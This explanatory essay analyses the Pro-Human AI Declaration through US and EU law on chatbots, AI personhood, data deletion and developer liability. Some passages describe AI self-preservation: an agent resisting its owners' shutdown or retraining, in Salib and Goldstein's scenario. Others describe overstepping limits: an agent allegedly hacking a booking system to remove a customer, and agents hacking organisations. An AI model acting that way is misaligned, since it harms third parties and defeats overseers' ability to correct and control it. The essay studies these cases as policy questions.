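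Legislators also weakened the bill before passing it. An earlier version, preserved by CalMatters, would have required companies to ensure that their chatbots pose no unreasonable risk of harm to minors, and would have let families seek punitive damages. The final law contains neither provision. Business groups led by the state's Chamber of Commerce had opposed the bill unless it was amended, though that doesn't prove they were behind these particular cuts. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported that technology companies were trying to shape such laws across the states to exempt some of their key products.

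Adam's Law also seems to leave a gap between the old duties and the new ones. It repeals SB 243's special duties towards known minors, and California laws normally take effect on 1 January, but most of the replacement duties start six months later. Unless another law fills the gap, a company could drop the break reminders for the first half of 2027.

The US House of Representatives passed its own package on children's online safety in June, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) noted that it differed from the Senate's versions. Several senators called it "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. By November, senators hoped to pass some measures through the annual defence bill. Mollenkamp's *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*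 (2026) reported that the measure Josh Hawley, the GUARD Act's sponsor, had got into the Senate's version was about suing platforms over sexual exploitation.

Florida's proposed AI Bill of Rights would have required minors to get a parent's consent before opening an account with a companion chatbot. The state Senate passed it in March 2026, but it stalled in the House despite lobbying by the advocacy group Humans First.

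On 9 March, five days after launching the Declaration, FLI announced a partnership with Florida's state agencies. The partnership didn't need a new law. A notice beside Hardin's press release describes two products, a training curriculum for crisis counsellors and a statewide form for reporting harm from AI companions. The form resembles the systems doctors use to report side effects of drugs already on sale. Such reports can reveal a danger that nobody thought to test for, but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many users had no trouble or how many families never filled in the form.

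### Labels in the European Union

The European Union (EU) has the broadest labelling law. The labelling duties in Article 50 of its AI Act began to apply in August 2026. Companies must make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious. Makers of AI generators must add marks to their output that software can detect, although the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market more time to do this. Anyone who publishes a deepfake, meaning a realistic fake image, recording or video, must disclose that it is fake.

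The EU's rule for AI-written text is narrower than the Declaration's "Bot-or-Not Labeling". It requires a visible label only if the text informs the public on a matter of public interest, and it exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. A love letter written by a chatbot would therefore need no visible label in the EU, but it would need one under the Declaration because the recipient could easily think a human wrote it.

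The broader rule would cause practical problems. Many people now write with AI, and the signers don't explain how much of an email a person has to rewrite before it stops being "AI-generated". If most emails carry a label, readers will ignore it, as they ignore cookie notices. Labels can also make unlabelled fakes more convincing, because swindlers won't add them and victims may take a missing label as a sign that the voice on the phone is real. The EU's combination of invisible marks on most output and visible labels on the most deceptive kinds seems a better starting point, though people can often remove the marks.

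### Free speech, age checks and lost benefits

Character.AI's argument about speech will return, since Conway left it open. If higher courts decide that a chatbot's replies are protected speech, a rule against "excessive praise" will be in more danger than a two-hour limit. The limit applies whatever the chatbot says, but to apply the praise rule a judge has to read the conversation and decide whether the chatbot praised the child too much. Notices that a chatbot isn't human are probably safest, because US courts generally allow governments to require plain factual disclosures from businesses. Civil liberties groups have also complained that the GUARD Act's language is too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill*.

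A company can't keep minors out unless it knows which users are minors, so adults may have to prove their age too, perhaps by giving identity documents to a company that could lose them. The Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornography sites in 2025, but it relied on the states' long-standing power to keep sexual material from children, which doesn't extend to ordinary conversation.

Adam's Law reduces the problem by having the phone's operating system or app store pass on an age bracket, such as 13 to 15, so the company never sees a passport. A child can still borrow an adult's phone, and a parent can enter the wrong age. Companies may also skip the check and give everyone the protections meant for children, but then adults would face a two-hour limit too.

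Strict rules could also keep useful tools from children. When Newsom was considering the bill he vetoed in 2025, the industry argued that it would deprive children of AI tutors and programs that detect early signs of dyslexia, Newsday reported. This is a fair objection to a broad ban. An AI tutor is less useful if it can't remember earlier lessons, and the legislators partly allowed for this in Adam's Law by letting chatbots retain some preferences for educational use.

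Teenagers also ask chatbots for advice they may not get elsewhere. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults* (McBain and colleagues, 2025) found that about 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and that more than nine in ten of those found it helpful. The Stanford study is a reason to be careful with the second figure, because people also like AI that flatters them. But a teenager with no therapist may be comparing the chatbot with having no help at all.

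In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for a technology-policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) opposes blanket bans and age verification and prefers transparency, targeted safeguards and parental controls. Her criticism applies more strongly to the GUARD Act than to Adam's Law, which itself relies heavily on safeguards and parental controls. But the children who most need parental controls may have parents who never open the settings. California deals with this by making the protective settings the default.

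Giving parents more control can be dangerous in some families. A gay teenager who confides in a chatbot because his father is violent could be worse off if the company alerts the father. Adam's Law lets companies withhold an alert that risks serious harm to the child and connect him to a crisis line instead. This exception is sensible, but the company has to guess what the father is like from the teenager's account alone. Mullin (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, makes a related complaint about another federal bill in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*.

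## AI personhood, personal data and liberty

Human Agency and Liberty, the declaration's fourth theme, has six principles on the legal status of AI, people's power over their own data, and AI's effects on freedom and skill. The theme comes closer to the question of whether an AI could be conscious than a ban on chatbots telling children that they are conscious, which California can impose without answering that question. The first principle, "No AI Personhood," makes two separate claims.

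*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* states that AI systems "must not be granted legal personhood" and "should not be designed such ...". A legislature could carry out the first provision by itself. The second is aimed at developers, and it would be pointless if no AI could ever deserve personhood. The coalition therefore accepted, perhaps without all its members noticing, that such an AI might be possible.

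### State laws against AI personhood

No AI system can hold rights or duties under US law. Legislators in 12 states have introduced bills since 2022 to keep it that way, and four states have enacted them, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026).

AI was a minor concern in the early state laws that denied it personhood. Idaho's law of 2022 also denies personhood to animals, natural features and inanimate objects, and Utah's law of 2024 adds weather and plants. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, interprets both as a backlash against campaigns to extend rights to nature, animals and AI. North Dakota's ban, which became law in April 2023, had more to do with AI itself. Its sponsor told Bloomberg Law that AI had grown in the past year in ways nobody could have anticipated (*US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures*, 2023).

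Tennessee's law, the newest, excludes AI, algorithms, software and machines from the legal definition of "person". The House passed it 93–2 and the Senate 26–6, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) lists among the reasons for it companies that appointed robots as chief executives and candidates who tried to run chatbots for office. The law took its final form on 28 April 2026, eight weeks after the Declaration's launch, but its sponsors had filed the bill in February 2025, so FLI's coalition can't have prompted it.

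Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill 94–2 in March 2026. LegiList's *HB 3546* shows no progress in the Senate after April. The sponsor, Cody Maynard, said AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would" (SAN, *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*). Maynard and the Tennessee sponsors are Republicans, but Adrielle Camuel, a Kentucky Democrat, proposed a similar law in September (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

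The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* is much broader. It would void any marriage to an AI system, stop AI from owning property or serving as a company director, and declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" of state law. Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, argues that only humans are made in God's image and that AI will "forever and always be non-sentient". The Declaration would also deny AI a legal status, but it contains no claim about what AI can feel. The Ohio bill may run out of time. In *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, Trau (2026) expected the legislature to pass no AI rules before its December deadline.

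These laws change little at present because AI has no rights for them to remove. They mainly bind judges, who could otherwise extend legal concepts case by case. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for legal rights for animals, has challenged Utah's law as a breach of the separation of powers. The case was still pending in June 2026, according to *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), an article in The Regulatory Review by Tony Rost, who runs the nonprofit The Harder Problem.

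Rost objects that the laws close the question permanently. He would prefer a ban that expires after ten years unless legislators renew it, or one they must review if a scientific body such as the National Academies finds that the evidence has changed. "Permanently" is too strong, because any later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute. But legislators seldom revisit a law that nobody complains about, and an AI system without rights would have no easy way to complain.

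### Why people compare AI with companies

A company is a legal person, though nobody thinks it has feelings. It can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued, but it can't vote or marry. If a delivery company's van hits a cyclist because its brakes were worn, the cyclist can sue the company without first working out which of 40 managers neglected them, and the company pays any damages from its own funds. Legislatures made companies legal persons because it was useful, and they chose which rights to include. They could do the same for AI without deciding whether it is conscious.

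Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that letting advanced AI own property and enforce contracts might make it less dangerous. They imagine an AI agent with goals that its owners don't share. The owners want to switch it off or retrain it, and the agent, expecting this, does better by resisting first. With these rights, it might gain more from years of peaceful trade than from one fight. It would also have something to lose, since a court could fine it or cut off its computing power. Such penalties might change its behaviour even if it felt nothing.

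AI Frontiers acknowledges that the comparison has limits. Legal threats deter a company because the people behind it fear prison or losing money, but nobody yet knows whether a fine would deter an AI agent. A dangerous agent could also use property rights to grow rich and powerful. And because AI is easy to copy, a developer could create a million new "persons" in an afternoon. It would be alarming if each had a vote, since they would outnumber the population of Wyoming.

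A legislature could respond by granting some rights and withholding others, such as allowing AI agents to hold money for damages but not to vote. The signers reject all such arrangements. They also want people to answer for what AI does, and people could easily shift the blame to an AI that had its own bank account. Their rule has an obvious gap, because an AI system could run a company that is already a legal person and so exercise most of a company's rights without having any itself. AI Frontiers notes that existing state laws leave this gap open. The Ohio bill would close it by voiding the appointment of AI to company offices.

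### Whether to build an AI that deserves rights

The second claim resembles a proposal by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), they start from the premise that two beings deserve different moral treatment only if they differ in some relevant way. They then argue that an AI could have no relevant difference from a human being, because it could suffer, make plans and care about others as people do. Such an AI would deserve similar moral consideration. They argue that being made in a laboratory would not reduce what people owe it. If anything, its makers would owe it more than they owe a stranger, as parents owe more to their child.

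The premise about possible AI is the easiest to dispute. Some scientists think consciousness requires a living body, and many religious signers presumably believe a person needs a soul, which engineers cannot create. But someone who only doubts that a machine could be conscious still has a problem, because an uncertain case can be harder to handle than a clear one.

Suppose a fire threatens one hospital patient and a computer running ten AI systems, and a rescuer can save only one of the two. Experts think there is a 20% chance that systems of this type are persons, in which case all ten are. The expected number of persons in the computer is 10 × 0.2 = 2, so a rescuer who maximizes expected lives saved will save the computer instead of the patient. That choice carries an 80% chance of letting the patient die for ten machines that are not persons, while saving the patient carries a 20% chance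 of letting ten persons burn. A better calculation would not remove this dilemma, so Schwitzgebel and Garza advise developers to avoid creating AI whose moral status is unclear.

Some would allow an AI that clearly deserves rights, provided that people then respect those rights, but the Declaration's signers wouldn't. The signers are vaguer about cases where it is unclear whether an AI deserves rights, which will probably arrive first. For example, a developer who thinks there is a 20% chance that its model deserves personhood could argue that it hasn't designed one that deserves it.

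The principle's two rules also have an awkward consequence when combined. If a developer breaks the second rule by building an AI that deserves personhood by the signers' own standard, the first rule would still deny it legal personhood. Legislators could soften this by protecting such an AI without making it a legal person, as cruelty laws do for dogs.

### Suleyman and the case for studying AI welfare

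In his August 2025 essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, Mustafa Suleyman, who signed the Declaration, warned that companies would soon be able to build "seemingly conscious AI". Such a system would combine a fluent personality, a long memory, apparent goals of its own and claims to have experiences. He saw no evidence that existing systems were conscious, but he expected many people to believe that AI was conscious, become more dependent on chatbots and campaign for AI rights, at the expense of people and animals who need protection. He wanted developers to leave out the features that create the illusion. His proposal is close to the Declaration's rule, under its third theme, that AI should not claim experiences it lacks.

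Suleyman also regards research on AI welfare as premature and dangerous, because he says it lends weight to the illusion. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues disagree. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), they argue that conscious AI is a realistic possibility in the near future. They ask companies to acknowledge the issue, assess their systems for signs of consciousness and prepare policies for treating them appropriately. A chatbot's answers about its feelings are not reliable evidence, since it learned to talk about feelings from human writing, so researchers look for structures that are important in theories of consciousness, such as a central workspace that shares information among specialised parts. Because the theories conflict, this method can give only a rough probability that a system is conscious.

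There is enough disagreement about whether AI could have inner experience to justify investigating it. The Regulatory Review cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, who put the chance of AI with some inner experience within a decade at roughly one in four. Anthropic calls the moral status of its model Claude "deeply uncertain". In April 2026 its researchers reported structures inside the model that resemble emotions and affect its behaviour, but cautioned that this doesn't show whether the model feels anything. Anthropic isn't a neutral judge, because it sells Claude, but its commercial interests conflict. An AI that seems to feel may attract customers, while an AI with rights would be much harder to sell.

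Suleyman is probably right that public discussion will persuade some people that their chatbot is suffering. But a developer can't follow the signers' second rule without some idea of what would make an AI deserve personhood, and that requires the research he wants to discourage. Training a model to deny having experiences could also destroy evidence of them if the denial were false. In the meantime, developers can take small precautions that hardly affect ordinary users. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations.

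### Deleting a person from a trained model

The "Data Rights and Privacy" principle would let people access, correct and delete their personal data, including in "AI training sets, and derived inferences". An AI company can delete a person's address from a training set if it can find every copy, which is harder than deleting a single entry from a shop's customer database. The principle doesn't explicitly mention models that have already learned from the data, but it also covers "active systems", which presumably includes them.

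Training repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers in a model so that it gets better at predicting text. A sentence containing one woman's postcode may shift many of those numbers slightly, as do millions of other sentences. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can isolate and delete her contribution like a database entry. The reliable remedy is to remove her data and train a new model from scratch. If that costs $100 million, retraining monthly to handle new deletion requests would cost $1.2 billion a year.

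Engineers can reduce the cost by splitting the data into separate parts and training a component on each, so that a deletion affects only one component. This works well for a few requests. If $k$ requests fall at random on $S$ equal parts, the expected share of components that don't need retraining is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{S}\right)^k$$

With 20 parts, one request leaves 95% of them untouched, but 100 requests leave only 0.6% untouched. A company also has to choose this design in advance, so it doesn't help with models already in use, as *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) points out.

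Researchers have therefore tried to make finished models forget. A common method partly reverses the training by adjusting the model to do worse on the data it should forget, while penalising changes that damage its other abilities. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) compared seven methods on facts about invented authors. To pass, a model had to be statistically hard to distinguish from one that had never learned the facts. Only the paper's own method passed in English, and one model treated with it kept about 97% of its measured general ability. After unlearning in English, that model also passed in Spanish and Italian but failed when the questions were in Hindi script.

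Other tests suggest that the methods often hide information without removing it. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, taught a model the private details of 400 fictitious people and then applied five unlearning methods. With one method, the model usually answered questions about postcodes with nonsense, yet an auditor with full access could recover up to 97% of the postcodes. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) found that supposedly forgotten information returned after a little more training.

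How much this matters depends on who has the model. Someone using a chatbot on a company's servers can only type questions, so hiding the answer does protect people, though imperfectly. But if a developer has published the model for download, anyone with the skill can inspect it or train it further. *Confess What You Know* (2026) describes another difficulty for the person asking for deletion. She can't see what the model memorised, so she may ask the company to remove her old address and forget to mention her phone number.

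"Derived inferences" are even harder to delete. Suppose a model has learned from thousands of shoppers that certain purchases suggest pregnancy. Deleting one woman's records leaves the pattern intact, so the model can make the same guess from her next order. The company can delete a note in her profile that she is probably pregnant, and a workable law would probably require only that.

Data outside the model is easier to erase, if the company finds all of it. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du et al., 2026) reviews an experiment on chatbots with a separate memory. When the researchers deleted conversations but left the summaries, about a fifth of the planted secrets could still leak in the worst case. When they deleted the summaries too, none leaked in their tests. Legislators could therefore require companies to keep personal data in stores they can wipe, block it from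 an existing model's answers and leave it out of the next model. Companies could do this now, though it falls short of full deletion. In the European Union, where people have had a general right to erasure since 2018, lawyers still dispute whether the right covers trained models.

### Trust, liberty, emotions and skills

The other four principles are less detailed. Under "Trustworthiness", the signers want AI that people can depend on, scrutinise and hold to account, and that doesn't serve "perverse private or authoritarian interests". An AI news service that secretly took orders from a dictator would plainly violate this principle. It's less clear whether a chatbot that recommends its owner's products serves a perverse interest or an ordinary commercial one.

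The "Liberty" principle would stop AI from curtailing individual liberty, speech, religious practice or association. Police would clearly violate it if they used face recognition to list everyone at a protest, because people might stay at home to avoid being listed. But a website that used AI to remove insults would also restrict speech, and the declaration doesn't explain why this should be worse than a human moderator removing the same insults. The US Constitution protects free speech against the government, not against private websites, so a law based on this principle would have to specify whom it binds.

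The signers would also forbid AI to "exploit" data about users' mental or emotional states. An app that detected that a girl felt ugly and showed her advertisements for diet pills would break the rule. A crisis chatbot has to use the same kind of data to recognise that someone is suicidal, and whether the rule would allow this depends on the meaning of "exploit". The EU's AI Act has a narrower rule that is easier to apply. It bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.

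"Avoiding Enfeeblement" calls for AI that empowers its users and doesn't enfeeble them, but the same tool can do both. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues looked at doctors in four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found a precancerous growth in 28% of examinations before AI was introduced, and in 22% of those they did without it afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so something else may have caused part of the fall. Even if AI caused all of it, patients may still be better off when their doctors use AI, and the signers give no way to weigh that benefit against the lost skill.

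## Liability for companies and criminal penalties for executives

The first four themes of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* mostly set out what AI companies must and must not do. The fifth, "Responsibility and Accountability for AI Companies," covers who pays and who might go to prison when something goes wrong. "No Liability Shield" would stop companies from blaming their AI, "Developer Liability" would let injured people sue, and "Personal Liability" would let prosecutors charge executives. "AI Loyalty" would hold AI that does a professional's job to that professional's legal duties.

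"Independent Safety Standards" calls for standards and oversight that the companies don't control. The accord that AI executives signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 wouldn't meet this demand. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), it has the companies carry out "layers of controls and audits" themselves, and Donald Trump called it "morally binding", which presumably means no court will enforce it.

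"No Regulatory Capture" would deny companies "undue influence" over the rules that govern them, but does not define "undue". Legislators need engineers to explain how models work, and the US Constitution protects lobbying. A law could more easily bar regulators from taking jobs at companies they have just inspected than bar companies from proposing bills.

Under "Failure Transparency", people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm and who is responsible. Courts can sometimes infer fault from the event itself, without knowing how the model works. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, gave the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. In less obvious cases, courts need records. FLI's model bill for state legislatures, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would require developers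 to keep logs, test results and incident reports for at least six years after a release. If a developer couldn't produce these records, the court could assume they would have hurt the developer's case.

### Three kinds of liability

Senator Josh Hawley compared AI to a faulty toy car in a statement published by the Senate Judiciary Committee. If the toy hurts a child, the parents can take its maker to court, and he asked why AI should be any different. Suppose a wheel comes off the car and the axle cuts the child. The parents' chances depend on the legal rule:

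- Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. The parents must prove that the maker did something careless, such as skipping the usual tests on axles, and that this caused the injury.
- Product liability depends on the car. The parents must show that it was defective, meaning badly made, badly designed or sold without a necessary warning. If one axle had a crack that no reasonable inspection would have found, the maker wasn't negligent but generally still has to pay.
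- Strict liability is liability without fault, and the cracked axle is a mild example. For abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, courts don't require a defect either. If they treated toy cars like dynamite, the maker would pay even when a perfectly made car hurt someone.

These rules overlap, because courts often judge a design or a warning by asking what a reasonable maker would have done.

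"Developer Liability" covers "defects, misrepresentation of capabilities, and inadequate safety controls". "Defects" is a term from product liability. To decide whether controls were "inadequate", a court would have to compare them with those of a careful company, which is a negligence test. The wording would not make a company pay for harm from a sound model with good controls. The signers therefore seem to want product liability with some negligence mixed in, rather than the strict liability that applies to dangerous activities such as using dynamite.

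FLI itself wants stricter liability than the Declaration calls for. In recommendations to the Senate, the Future of Life Institute (2024) had already asked for strict liability for the most advanced general-purpose systems. Its second model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would declare the development and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous and make developers pay for any catastrophe their models cause, however careful they had been. Signing the Declaration does not commit an organisation to supporting this bill. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts probably won't impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful.

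Even the milder rule is awkward to apply to AI. An inspector can compare a toy car with its blueprint, but there is no blueprint for a chatbot's answers. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* also points out that a chatbot can be safe at launch and become harmful after taking in new data. Lawyers can avoid some of these problems by challenging a feature instead of an answer, as Megan Garcia's did when they complained that Character.AI failed to check users' ages.

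### Air Canada and its chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, and it replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied for the refund within a week. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline didn't pay.

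Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". The famous phrase "separate legal entity" is his summary of the airline's argument and may not be how Air Canada would have put it.

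Rivers held that a company must take reasonable care to give customers accurate information, whether through a chatbot or on an ordinary web page, and that Air Canada hadn't. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded C$812.02, including interest and fees. (Two slips of addition in his decision seem to have cost Moffatt C$20.)

This is the result that "No Liability Shield" calls for, and the tribunal reached it two years before the Declaration by applying an ordinary negligence rule. Business Law Today cautions that the decision didn't come from a court, and it doesn't bind American judges. It was also an easy case, because the airline had put the chatbot on its own website to answer this kind of question.

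An incident in Australia, which Axios also describes, would be a harder case. A man told his AI agent to find him a place in a fitness class that was already full. The agent allegedly broke into the booking system and removed another customer. The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. The man had asked only for a place in the class, and the developer presumably didn't want its agent to hack the booking system. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something for which a person would be prosecuted, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

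"No Liability Shield" doesn't settle this. It says AI must not prevent those who deploy it from being responsible "for their actions". If "their actions" covers only what people do themselves, the man is responsible only for making the request. If it also covers what the agent did, he is responsible for a break-in that he may have had no reason to expect. FLI's model bills are clearer, at least for developers. Under either bill, a developer couldn't defend itself in a lawsuit by arguing that its model had acted autonomously or contrary to its design.

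### Deadlines for suing

Moffatt knew within months that the refund wasn't coming, but other harms take years to notice, so the signers want "statutes of limitation that account for harms emerging over time". A statute of limitation is a deadline for suing. If the deadline is counted from the injury, it can pass before the victim falls ill. Victims of asbestos had this problem, because the cancers it causes can take decades to develop.

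The most detailed federal proposal is the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a Senate bill by Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin. It would give people four years to sue, starting when they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. Time before they turned 18 wouldn't count. A boy who relied on a companion chatbot from the age of 12, and first had reason to connect it with his breakdown at 20, could sue until he was 24.

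FLI's bill on catastrophic harm gives victims six years to sue, starting when they discover the injury, and doesn't mention discovering its cause. Suppose a woman becomes severely depressed in 2027, and a study in 2035 traces thousands of such cases to one feature of a chatbot. Under the AI LEAD Act, she would probably have until 2039 to sue. Under FLI's wording, a court could rule that her deadline passed in 2033, unless it decided that discovering an "injury" includes learning what caused it. The developer might also have lawfully discarded its records by 2035, since FLI's other bill requires it to keep them for only six years after release.

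The European Union's new product liability rules, which cover software and are due to apply from 9 December 2026, also set an outer time limit. A maker's liability normally ends ten years after it puts a product on the market, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

Long deadlines for filing claims create problems because engineers leave, memories fade, and insurers struggle to price a claim that may arrive in 2050. The AI LEAD Act would also apply to harm that happened before it became law. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg thinks this could be unfair to companies. Companies can't redesign products they have already sold when a new rule takes effect, although people could always sue them for carelessness.

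### Criminal penalties and the Park case

The threat of damages is a weak deterrent against the largest disasters, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose an AI release has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, so a $5 billion precaution that removed the risk would be worthwhile for society. But a company worth $200 billion can lose at most $200 billion, so its own expected loss is only $2 billion, and it would save money on average by skipping the precaution. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, calls this AI's "judgment-proof problem". The threat of prison for executives isn't limited by the company's assets in this way.

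Under "Personal Liability", executives would face criminal penalties if they were "responsible" for prohibited child-targeted systems or for systems that cause catastrophic harm. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026), 77% of likely voters agreed. The principle would not cover an executive whose chatbot gave one customer ruinous tax advice. Lawmakers would also have to prohibit certain systems for children before the penalties for child-targeted systems could apply, and a general chatbot popular with 13-year-olds may not count as "child-targeted".

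US food and drug law shows how criminal penalties for executives can work. In 1971 federal inspectors found signs of rodents in a Baltimore warehouse belonging to Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. The Food and Drug Administration wrote to Acme's president, John Park, in Philadelphia. Park asked his staff, heard that the manager in Baltimore was dealing with the problem, and left it to that manager. Inspectors came back in March 1972 and found rodents were still getting in. Prosecutors charged Park personally, and a jury convicted him.

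The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975). Prosecutors only had to show that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or correct the violation and that he had failed to do so, not that he had intended it or taken part in it. A manager can escape conviction by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation. Park was fined $250, but two egg producers, Jack and Peter DeCoster, were each sentenced to three months in jail after salmonella in their eggs made thousands of people ill in 2010.

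The signers would have to decide whether "responsible" means what it did in United States v. Park. If prosecutors must prove that an executive intended a catastrophe, they will convict almost nobody. If they must prove that the executive knew of the danger, the chief executives safest from conviction will be those whose staff have learned not to report bad news to them. The Park rule removes that advantage because ignorance is no defence.

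Companies know how to keep rats out of a warehouse, but nobody knows how to guarantee that a frontier model will be safe. A chief executive could argue that no one could have prevented the failure, and if courts accepted that, hardly anyone would be guilty. Prosecutors would reply that anyone with the power to cancel the release could have prevented it, but that would make every executive whose model causes a disaster guilty. A rule based on recklessness seems more workable. It would apply to an executive who released a model after the company's own tests showed that it could help people make a biological weapon, but not to one who had tested carefully and missed something. Park's rule is easier to accept partly because a first offence without intent to deceive carries at most a year in prison. The 20 years that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar propose in their superintelligence bill would be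 very hard to justify on the same basis.

Causation is another gap. Suppose a terrorist kills 200 people with a pathogen after asking a model for help with one step out of thirty, which he might have found in a textbook. *Park* helps identify which executive is liable for a company's failure, but a jury would still have to decide whether the model caused the deaths.

The signers don't define "catastrophic" either, and proposed definitions differ. FLI's bill sets the threshold at 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Anthropic's draft of a federal safety law uses 50 deaths or $1 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. FLI would also add up the deaths from one developer's models over 12 months, so a chatbot that caused 100 separate suicides in a year would count as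 catastrophic, which many people wouldn't expect. FLI wrote its definition for lawsuits, and neither of its model bills contains criminal penalties.

### Loyalty from an AI adviser or therapist

Some professionals have a fiduciary duty to put their clients' interests first. Under "AI Loyalty", AI doing similar work would have to meet "all of those duties", including disclosure of conflicts of interest, informed consent and mandated reporting.

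Suppose a chatbot advises a retired nurse to put $200,000 into a fund that charges 1% a year, though a nearly identical fund charges 0.1%. The advice would cost her $1,800 a year. Under the declaration's principle, if the chatbot's owner earned a commission on the expensive fund, the owner would have to tell her so and still ensure that the chatbot recommended what was best for her. Registered investment advisers in the United States already owe this duty when software gives the advice. The principle would matter more for a general-purpose chatbot whose owner isn't registered as an adviser and sells advertising. FedScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner has asked for something similar, "a strong fiduciary regime" around AI agents in finance.

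Therapy is more difficult. If a 15-year-old tells a human therapist that her stepfather beats her, the therapist must report it to the authorities. A chatbot may not know her name or where she lives. If ten million teenagers used it and it wrongly flagged abuse for one in a thousand of them, its owner would send 10,000 false reports. Informed consent is also a problem, because if the chatbot begins by explaining when it will contact the authorities, the girl may not mention the abuse.

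Holding companies to a professional's duties is also in some tension with the Declaration's rule that AI must identify itself as "not a professional". Both rules can apply if the company owes the duties and the chatbot only discloses that it is not a professional. But companies often use such disclaimers to avoid those duties, and they would lose that protection. Legislators would still need to define when a conversation becomes therapy, since a user who complains about a bad week may not be seeking treatment. Illinois avoided some of these questions in 2025 by banning AI from providing therapy.

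### Liability bills and safe harbours in late 2026

No federal law settles who pays when AI causes harm. Congress has several bills to choose from, and the strictest was introduced after AI companies disclosed that their agents had hacked other organisations. A safe harbour, by contrast, protects a company from some lawsuits if it meets certain conditions.

| Proposal | Main rule | Stage |
|---|---|---|
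| AI LEAD Act (Durbin and Hawley) | Developers liable for carelessness, broken promises and defective products | Introduced September 2025 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents | Introduced autumn 2026 |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Developers liable for harm even if they took reasonable care | Draft, October 2026 |
| RISE Act (Lummis) | Safe harbour for developers that make certain disclosures | Introduced June 2025 |
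| SB 3444, Illinois | Safe harbour for critical harms, with conditions | OpenAI's support reported April 2026 |

The Center for Humane Technology, which later signed the Declaration, supported the AI LEAD Act in *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable*. Two more senators cosponsored the bill two weeks after the Declaration's launch, but PRIA's bill-tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, shows no votes. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and Durbin is retiring, so Hawley would need a new Democratic partner to reintroduce it.

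Hawley seems to have found one for his newer bill in Chris Murphy of Connecticut. The bill covers the companies that operate agents as well as their developers, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's draft goes further and would make it easier for third parties to sue, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). In the Australian case, the customer who lost a place in the class would be such a third party. Other senators have discussed a duty of care that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, as reported in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

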